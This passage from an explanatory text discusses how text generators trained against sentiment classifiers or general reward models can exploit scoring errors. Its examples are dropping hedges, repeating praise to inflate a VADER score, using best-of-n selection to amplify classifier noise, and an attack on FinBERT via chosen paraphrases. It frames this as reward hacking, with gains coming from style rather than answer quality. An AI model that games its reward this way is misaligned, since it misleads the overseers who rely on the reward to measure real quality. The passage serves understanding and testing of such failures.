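| Probability, classifier responds to "might" | 0.22 | 44% |
| Either, classifier ignores "might" | 0 | 50% |

Using the logit as the reward nearly eliminates hedges from the generator's output, while using the probability barely discourages them because the probability curve is almost flat at high scores. The generator learns to drop hedges because the classifier correctly scores hedged praise as less positive. The classifier measures positivity and cannot determine whether the film deserves confident praise.

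A generator can also exploit a classifier's scoring rules. VADER gives "great" a compound score of 0.62 and "great, great, great" 0.92. If VADER were the reward, repeating praise would raise it while adding little information about the film. The penalty for unnatural language limits this only to the extent that the original generator gave such repetition a low probability.

Training selects for these errors, so averaging doesn't protect against them. Even random errors inflate scores under selection. Suppose a developer scores 16 equally positive drafts and keeps the best, and the classifier's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winning draft will score about 0.18 too high on average, because the expected maximum of 16 such errors is 1.77 standard deviations. The attack on FinBERT benefits from selection in the same way when it picks from 25 paraphrases.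 If a particular word or phrase causes the error, the generator can learn to use it in every text.

### General reward models

Unlike sentiment classifiers, the reward models that developers use to train chat assistants learn from people's choices between two answers to predict which answer people would prefer overall. The standard formula gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as the logistic function of r_A − r_B, the difference between their rewards. An accurate warning about a dangerous drug, for example, can earn a high reward even though its sentiment is entirely negative.

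The same edit can therefore call for different changes in a sentiment score and a reward score. Changing "the treatment works" to "the treatment may work" should lower a positivity score. It should raise a general reward model's score if the evidence is weak and lower it if the evidence is strong. Replacing a word with a synonym should change neither score. If it raises the reward by 0.5, the formula predicts that 62% of people would prefer the reworded answer to the original.

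Adding the same amount to every answer's reward has no effect, because only differences between rewards matter. Errors are harmful when they favour one wording over another, and a useful test compares their size with the reward gap between a good answer and a bad one. If rewording changes the reward by more than that gap, the generator can gain more reward by changing its style than by improving its answer.
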